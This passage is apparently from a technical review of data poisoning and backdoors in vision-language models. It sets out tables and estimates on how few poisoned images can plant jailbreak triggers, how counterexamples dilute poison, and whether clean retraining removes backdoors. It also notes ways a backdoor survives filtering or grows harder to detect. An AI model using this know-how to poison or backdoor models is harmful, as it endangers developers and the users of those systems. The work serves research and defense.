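Tao and colleagues also reduced the number of poisoned photographs from 92 to one while keeping the training set at 9,198 images. Each cell gives the attack success rate measured with ChatGPT, then with Llama Guard.

| Poisoned photographs | Poison rate | ASR, role-play text | ASR, fiction text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 1% | 83.5% / 44.6% | 28.1% / 23.0% |
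| 9 | 0.1% | 61.4% / 60.0% | 0% / 0% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 62.5% / 68.0% | 8.3% / 4.0% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 60.0% / 80.0% | 0% / 0% |

As scored by ChatGPT, a model tuned on clean data gave harmful answers 8.8% of the time, so a single photograph with the role-play text appears to have raised that rate by 51 percentage points. If one sample is enough, a trainer gains little by removing most of the poison. Tao and colleagues calculate that a filter with a 99% chance of catching each poisoned sample would still miss at least one of 100 such samples 63% of the time.

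The single-photograph result is very uncertain. The poisoned training photographs are also the test photographs, so this result comes from just one photograph. All the percentages in the table fit five requests per photograph, allowing for a few answers that ChatGPT apparently failed to label. If so, the 60% is three harmful answers out of five, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the 0% is none out of five, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 50%.

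The row for nine photographs is more reliable because it would rest on about 45 answers. The two texts differ clearly in that row, at 61.4% and 0%, but this difference may not hold for other models. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, nine photographs gave 27.3% with the role-play text and 22.2% with the fiction text.

The role-play results also illustrate that m counts only the samples that teach the same thing. Each photograph is a separate trigger, so the model must learn 92 links from 92 photographs, with only one sample for each link. But all 92 samples teach the same text. The fiction text nearly stopped working at low counts, perhaps because the model needed many repetitions to learn it. The role-play text evidently needed fewer.

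Because the dataset size never changed, this experiment can't distinguish the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of the poison rate. It does show that a poison rate of 0.1% is not low enough to be safe, even in ordinary fine-tuning on fewer than 10,000 images.

### Clean examples of the attacked concept

A direct counterexample is a clean sample that uses the same direction as the poison but pulls the weight back toward zero. With m poisoned samples and c counterexamples of equal strength, long training brings the weight to

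w = w* × m/(m + c)

After one pass in random order, the learned share is about this fraction times 1 − exp(−ah(m + c)/B). For 50 poisoned samples and the same ah/B of 0.05, the share falls as follows.

| Direct counterexamples | Share of w* learned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 200 | 20% |
| 450 | 10% |

The fraction m/(m + c) is the poison rate among only the samples that involve the poisoned direction. Adding 100,000 unrelated pictures to the training set would not change any value in the table.

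For the dashboard-light poison, a counterexample is an ordinary photograph of a check-engine light with a correct description. A company that builds an assistant for drivers could easily collect several hundred of these for each warning light. A developer of a general assistant can't do this for every concept an attacker might choose, but it could cover the ones where a mistake would do the most harm. The real photographs might also protect the model by teaching it to distinguish their features from the slightly different features of the poisoned images.

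Counterexamples for a patch trigger are much harder to find, because the trainer would need pictures that contain the patch and have a correct answer, which requires knowing what the patch looks like. Clean examples of the same request without the trigger can't replace them. In the Llama fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned sample with a harmful request that had no trigger and was answered with a refusal, and the backdoor still worked. Those samples don't contain the trigger's direction, so training on them can't counteract it. They may even have made the backdoor more precise by teaching the model to comply only when the trigger was present.

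For ImgTrojan, the counterexample is the same photograph with an accurate caption. A popular photograph may appear several times in a web dataset. A trainer who removes duplicate images could then delete the accurately captioned copies and keep the poisoned one.

Untargeted poisoning is the easiest to dilute. A wrong count of giraffes affects the same weights as a correct count of giraffes or zebras, so nearly every correct answer in the dataset helps counteract it. The poison rate is therefore a sensible measure for this kind of poison. Gou and colleagues measured a large drop in accuracy when 60% of the answers were wrong.

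The best vision-language evidence on clean examples of one concept comes from an experiment that uses poisoning as a defense. Miao and colleagues poison private photographs with faint noise so that a model fine-tuned on them fails to recognize the person in new, unaltered ones.

Researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA on photos of ten people and varied the share of photos with protective noise. The model received either general requests to describe the picture or specific questions about the person.

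| Share of photographs protected | Recognition, general requests | Recognition, specific questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| 40% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| 60% | 58.6% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 50.7% | 66.5% |
| 100% | 2.1% | 7.2% |

When every photograph had the noise, the model recognized the person only 2% of the time after a general request. Leaving one photograph in five unprotected raised this to 51%. The dataset has about 25 images per person, including test images, so the unprotected fifth was probably at most five photographs of each person. Miao and colleagues say the protection is still meaningful at moderate levels, but they list its sensitivity to unprotected photographs as a limitation.

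The clean photographs had a larger effect than the formula for counterexamples, m/(m + c), suggests. With 80% of the samples poisoned, the formula would give the clean ones only a fifth of the influence. The effect was probably larger because the protected photographs attach the right name to features that ordinary photographs of the person don't have. They therefore don't counteract what the model learns from the clean photographs.

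A Shadowcast poison does contradict the clean examples, because it pairs the features of real check-engine photographs with a wrong description. A few correctly described photographs would probably be less effective against it than they were here. The unprotected photographs also seem to have replaced protected ones, reducing both the number and the proportion of poisoned examples.

### Clean follow-up tuning

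A trainer can also train on the clean data after the suspect data. In the one-direction model, samples unrelated to the trigger don't change the weight, so the backdoor should survive. But if ordinary pictures contain some of the trigger's direction, each one removes a little of the poisoned weight. The table shows how much would remain, with ah/B again at 0.05.

| Overlap e | After 2,000 clean samples | After 10,000 clean samples |
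|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 37% | Less than 1% |

The outcome is therefore very sensitive to the overlap, the learning rate and the length of the follow-up training, so two reasonable experiments could easily lead to opposite conclusions.

Tao and colleagues took the models they had poisoned with 92 photographs and trained them on 10,000 clean samples from LLaVA's instruction data. The table gives the attack success rates with and without the description step, in which the attacker first asks the model to describe the photograph.

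| | Role-play text, before | Role-play text, after | Fiction text, before | Fiction text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the description step | 83.5% | 20.3% | 28.1% | 39.6% |
| Without it | 20.3% | 18.9% | 0.4% | 28.4% |
| Points added by the step | 63.2 | 1.4 | 27.7 | 11.2 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is hard to erase, since only one of the four rates fell substantially. They suggest that the rates for the fiction text rose because instruction tuning makes a model less likely to refuse.

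The last row can be read more favorably. After clean tuning, the description step added almost nothing to the attack with the role-play text, and less than half as much as before with the fiction text. Clean tuning apparently weakened the link between the photograph and the jailbreak text in both models, but made them more willing to answer harmful requests in general. The untuned LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers 21.6% of the time, close to the rate that remained for the role-play attack. To find out how much of the remaining 39.6% came from the poison, researchers would need to give an unpoisoned model the same two rounds of training.

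The follow-up tuning also undid much of the ordinary training. BLEU scores for captions fell from 6.5 and 6.8 to 2.5 and 2.4, not far above the untuned model's 1.9. The answers in the instruction data probably differ in style from the long GPT-4V captions. Part of the backdoor may have disappeared only because the follow-up tuning overwrote the earlier fine-tuning in general.

Results for ordinary triggers conflict much more. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* and Yang and colleagues both planted the same six attacks in LLaVA-1.5's projector and then tuned the model on clean data. The table shows attack success rates on COCO captions before and after this tuning.

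| Attack | *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack* | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100% → 0% | 99.4% → 98.4% |
| Blended | 99.9% → 0% | 97.9% → 93.2% |
| ISSBA | 99.5% → 0% | 98.4% → 83.6% |
| WaNet | 99.1% → 0% | 98.6% → 96.3% |
| TrojVLM | 99.9% → 4.2% | 100% → 96.1% |
| VLOOD | 99.6% → 0.3% | 81.6% → 28.3% |

The successful cleaning in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack* took just 125 training steps, which covered 1,000 clean COCO images twice and updated only the projector. The poisoned training had used 6,000 images, 300 of them poisoned, for about 375 steps at the same peak learning rate. An attack the researchers built to withstand defenses kept about two-thirds of its success after the same cleaning.

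The amount of poison might explain part of the difference, because Yang and colleagues chose poison rates that would make each attack strong. Their versions of TrojVLM and VLOOD may also have been harder to remove because *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack* trained both without the attacks' special loss terms. The missing loss terms can't explain the difference for the other four attacks.

The success rates in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack* also come from models that discard most image tokens to save computation. This is probably not the main cause either, because the six attacks worked about as well with the reduced tokens as with all of them before the cleaning. Differences in the follow-up training, such as its learning rate or length, seem more likely to matter, given how steeply the remaining share changes in the one-direction model. Running both cleaning procedures on the same poisoned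 models would settle the question.

A larger gap in the comparison is that *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack* gives no caption scores after the cleaning, so the models may have lost some of their ability along with the backdoors. In Yang and colleagues' LLaVA tests, caption scores rose by 7 to 21 points during the clean tuning, which suggests the models learned from the clean data, but they mostly kept the backdoor.

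Yang and colleagues' results on Qwen3-VL show why the missing scores matter. On VQAv2 questions, clean tuning reduced the success rate of five of the six attacks to 7.2% or less, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 18 to 75 points in the same five cases. For the blended trigger, attack success fell from 97.5% to 0.2% and accuracy from 83.6% to 8.7%. A model that answers almost nothing correctly will not reliably produce the attacker's phrase either. In the sixth case, VLOOD, accuracy held up, but the attack still worked 94.0% of the time.

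Yang and colleagues also examined the weights of LLaVA's projector and found that at least 93% of the update's energy along the poisoned directions remained after clean tuning. This is close to what the one-direction model predicts for unrelated clean data. The other existing defenses they tried also left at least 93%, while OrthoPurify, which removes those directions explicitly, left at most 17%. But the attack can fail even if a poisoned direction remains in the weights, because the backdoor also depends on the projector's ordinary task directions, which clean tuning can change.

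Clean training also removes backdoors slowly and unevenly in text models. When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor gradually weakened. The speed depended on how they had distributed the poison during training, though they tested too few arrangements to find a pattern. In one experiment, attack success declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it fell by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in clean training.

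In that experiment, the poisoned model had sometimes switched languages after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Continued training on clean text also quickly corrected this, while the real trigger kept working. A little clean training could therefore make a backdoor harder to discover by accident.

More thorough retraining may be more effective. Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors they planted during pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a text model into an assistant. They caution that their models were fairly small and that other researchers have seen backdoors persist through safety training in larger ones.

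Clean follow-up data should work best when it directly contradicts the poison, but none of these studies used data of that kind. In the one-direction model, 50 poisoned samples followed by 50 counterexamples leave about 8% of w*, compared with 50% when the trainer mixes the two, because no later poison pulls the weight back. A trainer worried about warning lights could train on the suspect data first and finish with correctly labeled photographs of each light. The order would make no difference to a trigger the trainer doesn't know about, and apparently nobody has tried this ordering on Shadowcast.
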